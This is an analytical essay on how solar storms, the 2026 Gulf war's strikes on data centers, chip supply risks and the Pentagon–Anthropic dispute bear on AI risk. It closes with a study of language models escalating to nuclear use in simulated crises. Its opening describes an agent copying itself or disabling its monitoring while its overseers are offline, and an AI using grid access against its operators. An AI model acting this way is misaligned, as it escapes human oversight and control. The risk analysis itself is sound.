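A storm could leave an AI running while its supervisors can't work. Suppose a company's data center is in Texas, where the power is on, but the staff who monitor its models live in a blacked-out part of the Northeast. Their phones and home internet fail within hours. If the models are acting as agents, with access to other computers, they may continue for days with nobody reading the alerts. A model inclined to copy itself elsewhere or disable its own monitoring would have a better chance of succeeding. The company could guard against this by making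 agents stop when no person has checked in for an hour, though customers would then lose the service during the emergency.

Even if this happened, it might add little to the overall risk. Suppose the chance of losing control is spread evenly over ten years, and a storm makes ten of those days 100 times as dangerous as usual. Those ten days would carry as much risk as 1,000 ordinary ones, which raises the ten-year risk by about 27%. Since a 250-year storm has a 4% chance of occurring in the decade, the average increase is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but such a rare and brief event is unlikely to raise the risk much unless its effects outlast the blackout.

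The other route could have longer effects. To restart a dead grid, operators have to start a few power stations that need no outside supply, connect lines one by one, and add customers in small groups so that demand never exceeds generation. If dozens of substations were out of service, their restart plans might no longer work. They might give an AI system direct control over switches because it could find new plans faster, without the months of testing they would normally require. If this worked, they might never take that control away.

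There are good reasons to doubt this. Grid operators tend to be cautious, and an AI service may be hard to reach when communications are down. If a system restored power badly, that would be an ordinary malfunction. It would become a loss of control only if the system used its access against the operators' wishes and they couldn't remove it. Utilities may also adopt such tools without any solar storm. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites regulators' warnings that stress on the grid is becoming normal. It would help if emergency permissions expired after, say, 30 days, so that keeping the AI in charge required a deliberate decision.

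### Outages that stop AI, and AI that predicts storms

A blackout also stops dangerous AI systems, and a long one would delay training runs. But a storm that affected 1.5% of Americans would barely slow the industry, and one large enough to halt AI development for a year would itself be a catastrophe. Companies might hurry afterwards to make up for lost time.

AI may do more good by improving forecasts. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (September 2026) presents a machine learning system that predicts where a storm is likely to cause damage 30 to 60 minutes before it arrives. NASA had already described an AI model that gives 30 minutes of warning anywhere on Earth. Sidik's *U.K. Space Weather Prediction System Goes Operational* reports that a British system forecasts currents in the grid 30 minutes ahead. Half an hour is enough for a grid operator to halt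 maintenance, bring more generators online and switch some lines, as New Zealand did. An AI company could save its training runs and call in staff. Good forecasts also make it less likely that someone mistakes a storm for an attack, as American commanders nearly did in 1967.

According to the review *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026), deep learning predicts the largest magnetic disturbances better than simple methods do. Directly forecasting the current in a transformer is feasible at sites with good instruments, but no site in England or Wales currently has them.

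The amount of warning also depends on the storm's speed. Many forecasts rely on spacecraft that measure the solar wind about 1.5 million kilometers before it reaches the Earth. At 500 kilometers per second, the solar wind covers that distance in 50 minutes. The cloud that caused the Carrington Event traveled at roughly 2,000 kilometers per second, which would leave about 12 minutes. Forecasting models would also have to predict the effects of such a storm without a comparable one in their training data.

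## The 2026 Gulf war: strikes on data centers and threats to chip supply

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Over the next two days, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most ships. Before the war, roughly a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the strait, according to MarineLink's *Fifth Qatari-Controlled LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz Strait* (2026). The war threatened AI directly, by damaging computers, and indirectly, through a supply chain that runs from Qatar's gas fields to Taiwan's chip factories.

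Unlike a solar storm, an attacker can choose its targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

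### Zones designed for accidents

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. A bank can run the same program in two zones so that if one fails, the other takes over, often without customers noticing.

Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the zones of a region all lie within 100 kilometers of one another. They are this close so that copies of the same data can stay identical. A signal in a fiber-optic cable takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, so a program can wait for the second copy to confirm every change. If the second copy were 5,000 kilometers away, each confirmation would take about 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for many programs. But keeping the zones this close together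 also means that one war can reach them all.

If each zone failed for one day every ten years on average, and the failures were independent, two of the three zones would be down on the same day about once in 12,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a region with three zones can look almost indestructible. The calculation covers only accidents. An attacker who disables one zone and sees that the service still works has a reason to attack the next.

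### Seventeen hours between two failures

AWS's UAE region has three zones, numbered 1 to 3. According to AWS's public incident log (2026), the first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, when objects hit a data center in zone 2 and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators, so the site lost both its main and backup supply, as the telecommunications node in Rome did in 2004.

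That evening AWS said that customers who ran their programs in several zones were unaffected. It advised others to start replacement machines in the two remaining zones or in another region. Demand in those two zones rose so much that some customers had to wait or accept a different type of machine. At about 10 a.m. on March 2, zone 3 also lost power. AWS had opened its log entry on the failure in Bahrain three minutes earlier.

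The log shows that the two UAE zones failed more than 17 hours apart, though some accounts, including TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describe the strikes as simultaneous. AWS's main storage service, S3, is designed to survive losing all of one zone, and it worked normally after zone 2 went down. After zone 3 went down too, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed. Customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region, even in zone 1, which no drone had hit.

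The common-cause failure set off a cascade. Many other AWS services rely on S3 and on a database called DynamoDB, so they couldn't fully recover until those two did. The website that customers use to manage their machines also broke down when they needed it to move their work elsewhere.

Because it happened in a war, the loss of zone 2 was a warning that zone 3 was also in danger, whereas an accidental fire would have been almost no evidence of that. Customers who left the region during those 17 hours avoided the second failure, but anyone who followed the advice to use another zone and picked zone 3 lost their machines twice.

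### From hours to never

AWS's estimates of the recovery time in the UAE grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery in several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only in zone 2; no date for full service |

The first estimates would have been reasonable for a power failure. AWS didn't say publicly that drones had caused the damage until a day and a half after the first strike, and it had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

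The outage quickly affected daily life in the Gulf. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, several payment firms and three of the UAE's largest banks reported disruptions. Many businesses recovered within days by moving to AWS regions in Europe, Asia or the United States. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that used the damaged region, also moved, then restored its missing data by hand from computers in its office. When the site came back online, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down.

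Customers in Bahrain had more warning. The region lost one zone in March, but the remaining zones kept it running for about a month while AWS urged customers to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports further strikes over the following weeks. In April the region lost a second zone and became unavailable, but most customers had moved by then. In September AWS gave up on restoring anything held only in Bahrain, saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

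A backup in another country would have protected the rest, but AWS leaves such backups to its customers. Some customers may not have been allowed to make one, because many governments require banks or public agencies to keep certain data inside the country. These rules are sometimes meant to keep data away from foreign governments, but they can also leave it within range of those governments' missiles. AWS mentioned the rules when it told customers to choose a new region.

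### What the strikes did to AI

AI services failed too. In mid-November AWS still gave its most severe status in both regions to Bedrock, which lets companies rent AI models, and SageMaker, which helps them build their own. But a business in Dubai can use a model that runs in Europe with only a fraction of a second's extra delay. Chan notes that the disruption stayed local, whereas earlier AWS outages caused by software had spread around the world. Software errors are probably still a bigger threat to most AI users than drone strikes in the Gulf.

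The war may also have slowed the construction of new AI data centers in the region. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans to use a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex in the UAE. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease by September 2026, and the UAE was considering underground data centers. The lease had already gone unsigned for nine months when the first drone struck, so the war doesn't explain all of the delay. AI companies can also build elsewhere. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, so the loss of a few sites would hardly change the pace of AI development.

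The attack may matter more as a precedent. As armed forces come to depend on commercial AI, their enemies have more reason to attack the data centers that run it, which mostly serve civilians. An Air Force contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that the US government keeps its classified work in American facilities, although some contractors' data may have been at the sites that Iran hit. If that account is right, the strikes probably did more harm to banks and delivery companies than to the American military. Data centers are large and hard to hide, and their guards, fences and cameras don't stop drones.

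### From the Strait of Hormuz to a chip factory

The war also affects AI less directly, through Taiwan, which leads the world in making logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the AI processors that Nvidia and others design. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French research institute Ifri, describes how the war affected Taiwan's chip factories through electricity and helium.

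Taiwan generated almost 48% of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas in 2025. Qatar supplied 34% of that gas, so Qatari gas produced about 16% of the island's electricity. Chip factories run day and night, and even a brief power failure can ruin the silicon wafers in production.

Helium is a byproduct of certain gas fields. Chip factories use it for cooling and to find leaks, and no other gas can replace it at scale. In 2025 about 86% of Taiwan's helium imports came from Qatar, compared with 5% from China and 4% from the United States. Four years earlier, Qatar had supplied only 46% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Buying more from Qatar made sense every year until the war because its helium was plentiful and cheap, but the growing dependence was what Arnscheidt and colleagues call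 a latent risk.

The losses of gas and helium were linked because both products came from the same industrial complex, Ras Laffan, and left through the same strait. Attacks on Ras Laffan cut Qatar's capacity to export gas by about 17% and its helium exports by about 14%, and repairs could take three to five years. The closure of the strait reduced deliveries far more than this damage did. Only nine loaded gas tankers left the Gulf between the start of the war and June 9.

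### How Taiwan avoided a shortage in the spring

In March, QatarEnergy declared force majeure on some long-term contracts for up to five years, meaning it would not be liable for missed deliveries because the cause was beyond its control. Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main helium suppliers, warned that month that the world market was tightening. But Taiwan had still kept its power stations and chip factories supplied when Simorre's memo appeared on April 17.

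| Supply | Situation by mid-April | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Enough for April and May, with June nearly settled | About $6.5 billion extra for CPC, the state importer, by June or July, including dearer oil |
| Electricity | Supply maintained, with no increase in consumer prices | About $315 million extra a month for Taipower, the state utility |
| Helium | TSMC reported "no significant impact at this stage" | Prices nearly doubled in some cases; small chipmakers suffered most |

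CPC replaced the Qatari gas largely with cargoes from the United States and Australia, some of which were on their way to Japan and South Korea. Taiwan reportedly arranged this with Japan and South Korea, which need its chips. This buffer was therefore mostly gas that other countries had planned to burn, and it depended on their cooperation and on ships being able to reach Taiwan. The government also asked one coal-fired power station to produce more. Taipower applied to renew the license of a nuclear plant that had closed in 2025, but a restart could take up to a year and a half.

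TSMC had expanded its helium recycling after earlier shortages, particularly one in 2021, and Simorre gives recovery rates of up to 80 to 90%. A factory that uses 100 units of helium a month and recovers 85 has to buy 15. If 86% of those came from Qatar, it loses about 13 units a month because of the war, compared with 86 if it didn't recycle. The factory still has to replace those 13 units, since its prewar purchases already accounted for recycling, but 13 are much easier to find in a tight market than 86. If it raises its recovery rate to 90%, it needs only 10 new units a month and still gets about 2 from other suppliers, so the gap shrinks to about 8.

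Air Liquide planned to use its underground store in Europe and redirect helium from other regions, and the industry also bought from the United States and Canada. Helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so TSMC could pay almost any price for it. Smaller companies that make older types of chips couldn't, and they often had no recycling equipment and waited longer for deliveries.

The government also had a political reason to keep electricity cheap, since Taiwan had local elections in November. It proposed to give CPC $11 billion in new capital over four years. Large factories' electricity bills did not reflect the high price of gas, so taxpayers in effect subsidized the chip industry. Simorre warns that the losses leave the state companies with less to invest in gas storage, power lines and cyber defense. Keeping electricity cheap may therefore have left Taiwan more vulnerable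 to the next shock.

### From May to December

Industry sources told Simorre that shortages of some chips could develop if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter of 2026. A ceasefire that began on April 8 made shortages look avoidable for a time. In June Iran agreed to extend it and lifted its blockade. Liu (2026) reported in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* that CPC then expected Qatari gas from early September. But within days the Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed again in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon. MarineLink reported in *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026) that the ship-tracking company Kpler saw 26 vessels pass on June 20 and five the next day.

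Fighting resumed on July 8. gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026) reported that Qatar sent no liquefied gas through the strait for more than three weeks after an attack on one of its tankers. In August Kpler detected no Qatar-linked gas tankers passing through, though some may have crossed with their tracking devices off. Traffic picked up in September. MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) listed deliveries and destinations in India, Pakistan and China. Late that month Qatari shipments reached their highest level in over two months, but gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026) still described a worldwide shortage. In early December most ships still couldn't use the strait normally.

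In July, Taiwan's economics ministry rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, that an interruption of the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). A week later, when the conflict spread to the Red Sea, the ministry started planning its winter fuel supply early. In *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, Chuang (2026) described supply at that point as stable, with little effect on consumers.

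Helium supplies looked less secure. On July 10 China restricted helium exports to protect its own supply. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took this as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. The United States had meanwhile become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

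The disruption has therefore lasted into the fourth quarter, as Simorre's sources feared. That doesn't prove the shortages arrived, but TSMC's reassurance in April and the ministry's in July came too early to show how chipmakers fared in the autumn.

### How long a buffer lasts

Even in April, TSMC's statement was weaker evidence than it may seem. A factory that has fully replaced its lost supply and a factory that is slowly emptying its tanks would both report no impact. The difference appears only when the tanks run dry. If S is the stock, D is what the factory needs to buy each day and R is what still arrives, the stock lasts for

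T = S / (D − R)

days. Suppose a chipmaker had 60 days' worth of helium purchases in storage on February 28 and lost 86% of its supply. This stock is invented, since the actual one is not public.

| Share of the lost supply replaced | Stock lasts | Tanks empty in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | Early May |
| Half | 140 days | Mid-July |
| Three quarters | 279 days | Early December |
| All | Indefinitely | Never |

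A company that replaces three quarters of its lost supply can work normally for nine months and then stop. This can be misleading, because the longer the stock lasts, the more the problem seems to have gone away. Modest improvements are valuable because, by the same formula, replacing three quarters of the loss instead of half doubles the time available for repairs, new contracts or a ceasefire.

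Countries may also be relying on the same backup supply. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could each plan to buy American helium if Qatar's supply failed. Each plan would seem sound on its own, but in a shock that hit all three, they would compete for the same helium. A government that stopped exports to protect its own industry, as China's did, would leave less for everyone else. South Korea produces much of the memory that AI processors need, so a helium shortage there could delay AI systems even if TSMC had plenty.

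Wang (2026) points out in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that the new arrangement also concentrates risk in the United States. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its liquefied natural gas from about 10% to between 15% and 20% by 2029. American gas doesn't pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but an export ban or a dispute with Washington could threaten supplies of both gas and helium, as the war in the Gulf did. Taiwan's chip industry association has suggested a strategic helium reserve, like those many countries keep for oil. It would help in either case, but only until it ran out.

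If helium did run short, AI developers would probably be among the last chip buyers to suffer, because they pay more than almost anyone else. Simorre's industry sources expect manufacturers to serve their most profitable customers first, which would leave car and consumer electronics companies without chips.

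## Whether war weakens the safeguards on AI

The Gulf war damaged data centers and threatened the supply of chips. A war can also change the rules that companies and governments set for AI. Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, has modeled how rivalry and war could increase other dangers. A version of the argument appears in *Great power conflict*, a guide from 80,000 Hours for people choosing careers. Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three.

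### Clare's three routes

The first route is international tension, which even without fighting makes governments cooperate less and gives them more reason to race. In 2022, for example, China left climate talks with the United States in protest at American diplomacy over Taiwan. With AI, governments could stop warning each other about dangerous models, in addition to cutting corners as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect in a race. Clare is unsure how large this effect is. Tension may even lower some risks, since rivals also invest in defenses, and countries with different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare therefore doesn't estimate a number for this route, although it may matter most for AI safeguards.

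On the second route, the war itself is the catastrophe. Nearly all the risk in the calculation comes from weapons not yet invented, which could include AI weapons. If such weapons exist, Clare guesses a 30–70% chance that someone would use them in a century with a great-power war, and a 5–30% chance in a century without one. The guessed chance that their use would then cause an existential catastrophe is 0.5–25% with a war and 0.1–15% without one. At the midpoints of these ranges, catastrophe is about five times as likely with a war as without one. At the geometric midpoints, which suit such wide ranges better, it is about 11 times as likely. Both multipliers are as uncertain as the guesses behind them.

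On the third route, humanity survives the war but is weakened when it meets another danger, or the winner imposes its rule permanently. AI could be that other danger, and AI surveillance could help the winner stay in power. Clare considers both outcomes very unlikely, at around 1 in 10,000 even if a war occurs, partly because disasters big enough to kill the survivors have been extremely rare in history. That rarity is a reason to worry less about asteroids, but it is weak evidence about AI, which has no comparable history.

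### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic overlapped with the war against Iran. The dispute is only a partial test of Clare's model because Iran is not a great power, but court records document it almost day by day. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

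American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let them use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The company argued that existing law wasn't written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

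In fall 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he will exclude the company, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits |
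| February 26 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and some others six months. Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" |
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation, which Anthropic receives on March 4 |

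The military therefore still had Claude in its systems when the war began. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that Claude sorted and analyzed intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the contractor Palantir. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that humans made the final decisions, but the military didn't name the tools in its confirmation. Claude probably played some part. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether it did anything the two limits prohibited. Even Anthropic can't see what the department asks its models.

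### The department's case

Hegseth mainly argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time to ask. A commander under missile attack might not have time to call.

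The department also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president on January 3. Michael wrote that this made him wonder whether Anthropic would disable its software. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government, arguing more generally that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

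The argument about authority is serious and would justify choosing another supplier. Amodei had offered to help with the switch. But Hegseth also told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no law allowed this.

The fear of sabotage had less support. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version first. By the summer the government was instead arguing that AI models are opaque, so a new one might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that this is true of every company's models. Two appeals judges had also stressed this opacity in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But a model too unpredictable for the military to trust also seems too unpredictable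 to kill people without human approval, which was Anthropic's reason for one of its limits. The department could reply that this judgment, too, belongs to the military.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage one, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public.

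In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, under which a supplier's motives don't matter. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

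Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The department stopped using Claude by early October, missing its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. Meanwhile it expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the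 case as ongoing in mid-November, with no settlement.

### What the war changed

The war can't have started the dispute, which was already months old when the bombing began. Even Trump's order came a day before the bombing. Officials who knew an attack was coming may have wanted to settle the dispute first, which would explain the short deadline, but the court records contain no evidence of this.

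War could still have hardened positions afterwards. On March 2, two days into the fighting, Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation, and he faulted the company for questioning the use of its technology during active operations. But that second complaint was apparently about Venezuela. On March 4, the fifth day of the war, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which they would have been very unlikely to do if the war had convinced them that the company was a saboteur.

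The war's clearest effect was in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order of April 8, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial objections and would probably suffer harm it could never recover. But they sided with the government because they did not want to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Their other reasons included the broken relationship between the two sides and the deference courts usually show on national security, so they might have refused in peacetime too. The war at least gave them a strong reason to let the exclusion continue for months before anyone had ruled on whether it was legal.

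The war's effect on what the military used is harder to find. The war didn't stop the removal of Claude, and the delay in removing it seems to have been technical. A common cause may explain the timing better than the war does. An administration that dislikes limits on military force might be more willing both to attack Iran and to reject a supplier's conditions. In that case, the dispute would have been much the same without the war.

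The case is more informative about which safeguards a government can remove quickly. The version of Claude for national security had three safeguards. The first was Anthropic's training of the model to follow human values and intentions. The second was a monitor that recorded how risky each request looked, but it couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't read the results. The third was the usage policy with the two limits, which was only a contract. The department could not negotiate away the training, but it could switch to another supplier, and then it no longer needed the contract. As long as several companies sell capable models, one company's limits restrain the military only if the others insist on them too. The remaining safeguard is the law, which Congress can change. It may also not yet cover what AI can do, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

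### Would a slowdown survive a war?

Three proposals of November 30, 2026, would slow AI development or put it under firmer control. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. British prime minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" between countries, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. None of these terms specifies what would happen if war broke out.

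Each proposal would probably be vulnerable in a different way. Anthropic can end its delay at any time, and a government at war might press it to do so. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it is unclear whether the law could force a company to train a new model, but a company that has paused would have to expect the government to try. An agreement between companies could fail as Anthropic's limits did, if the military finds one member willing to leave it. A compact between countries might survive a war in the Gulf but collapse if its members fought each other.

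A wartime clause might help if, for instance, it let a government stop disclosing incidents for 90 days but required it to keep testing models and to keep humans in control of weapons. Such a clause would also give governments an easy way to avoid the rules, and a country that feared defeat might ignore it. But without one, officials would have to decide which safeguards to suspend when they have the least time to think, in the first days of a war.

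Danger can also push enemies to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, while they had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. A disease can spread back to the country that released it, so both had something to gain from a ban. AI that escapes human control would similarly threaten whoever built it, and rivals might accept this sooner after a frightening incident in a war than through years of conferences.

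The Soviet Union signed the convention but went on developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. The treaty provided no inspectors who could have caught the violations. The United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969, so it gave up little by signing, whereas armies want AI badly. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Countries that agreed to limit AI would need some way to check each other's data centers, and few governments would let an enemy's inspectors into theirs during a war.

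## AI advice in a nuclear crisis

On May 23, 1967, interference from the Sun disrupted all three radar sites that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, and it at first looked like jamming. American commanders considered full-scale jamming a possible act of war, and the Air Force got additional aircraft ready to launch.

Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016) reconstruct the incident in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*. Some of them were there as Air Force officers or helped to analyze it afterwards. A solar flare had sent out a record burst of radio waves, which take about eight minutes to reach the Earth. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and England all had the Sun in view and picked up the burst. The geomagnetic storm, the part that threatens power grids, arrived about 40 hours later.

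The North American air defense command had a small solar forecasting office. AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) quotes Arnold Snyder, the forecaster on duty, who remembered being asked about solar activity and answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away." The command also learned that all three sites were in sunlight, and the interference faded as the burst did. The additional bombers stayed on the ground. If they had taken off, commanders might have struggled to call them back, because the Sun was also disrupting radio links. Crews had orders to complete their mission unless someone clearly recalled them.

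Much of the evidence comes from participants' memories and from tributes to a dead officer, and nobody can show what commanders would have done without the forecasters. But the episode is still a good example of a natural shock raising nuclear risk through a misread signal. Something similar happened in July 2002, when another solar flare made an American radar site report several incoming objects that didn't exist.

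### What an AI adviser would change

An AI adviser might have identified the cause of the 1967 radar disruption faster than Snyder's office did, or it might have reinforced the commanders' fears, depending largely on what data it received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each radar site breaks down on one day in 1,000 and that the Soviet Union jams all three on one day in 100,000. If breakdowns are independent, all three sites break down together on one day in a billion. An adviser that considers only these two explanations will conclude that jamming is 10,000 times as likely as coincidence.

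A solar burst could also blind all three sites at once. If this happened once every ten years, or on about one day in 3,650, the Sun would be 27 times as likely an explanation as the Soviet Union. An AI system connected to solar observatories could work this out within seconds, but one that received only radar data might recommend preparing for war, with reasoning that looked sound.

A model trained on past radar signals would also have faced severe distribution shift. The burst was stronger at some of the measured frequencies than any earlier burst on record, and the military had accepted a major upgrade of the radar network only eight days before.

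The radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, so a quick diagnosis from an AI would leave officers more time to check it. But an officer who acted on the first answer would miss any evidence that emerged later. Some of the best evidence in 1967 came from waiting, since interference that fades along with a solar flare probably isn't jamming.

Shared errors are another danger. In 1967 the forecasters relied on observatories that were independent of the radars. If the radar analysts, the forecasters and the president's staff all consulted the same AI model, they might treat three matching answers as independent confirmation when a single mistake had produced all three.

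Researchers have mostly tested something else, namely what models recommend once a crisis is under way.

### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other has a much larger army.

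On each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's next move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which need not match the announcement. They move simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action has a hidden number, from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher number usually gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

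The game also includes accidents. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, which can be as mild as a warning, the game has a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. The opponent sees the result but isn't told that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

Payne reports that models made tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of games and threatened strategic strikes, such as those on major cities, in 76%. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

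| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through accidents |

The first column counts every action numbered 450 or more, including two threats, at 850 and 950. A model that threatened cities without having fired anything would therefore count as having used tactical weapons. An accident could also push a model over the threshold, since the step just below 450 is a nuclear threat. The true rate of deliberate use is probably lower than 95%, though likely still high. Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*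 (2026) uses the figure in that milder sense, so readers of the press release and readers of the paper could form quite different impressions.

### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, victory went to whoever held more territory. The deadline mattered most for GPT-5.2. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its games and never beat another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

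Payne concludes that a model may seem safe in one setting and behave dangerously in another. That seems right, but the deadline may not be the main cause. The deadline games also used different stories. In one, the model read that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the country's leaders, and the model read that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same story with and without a deadline would largely settle whether the deadline is the main cause.

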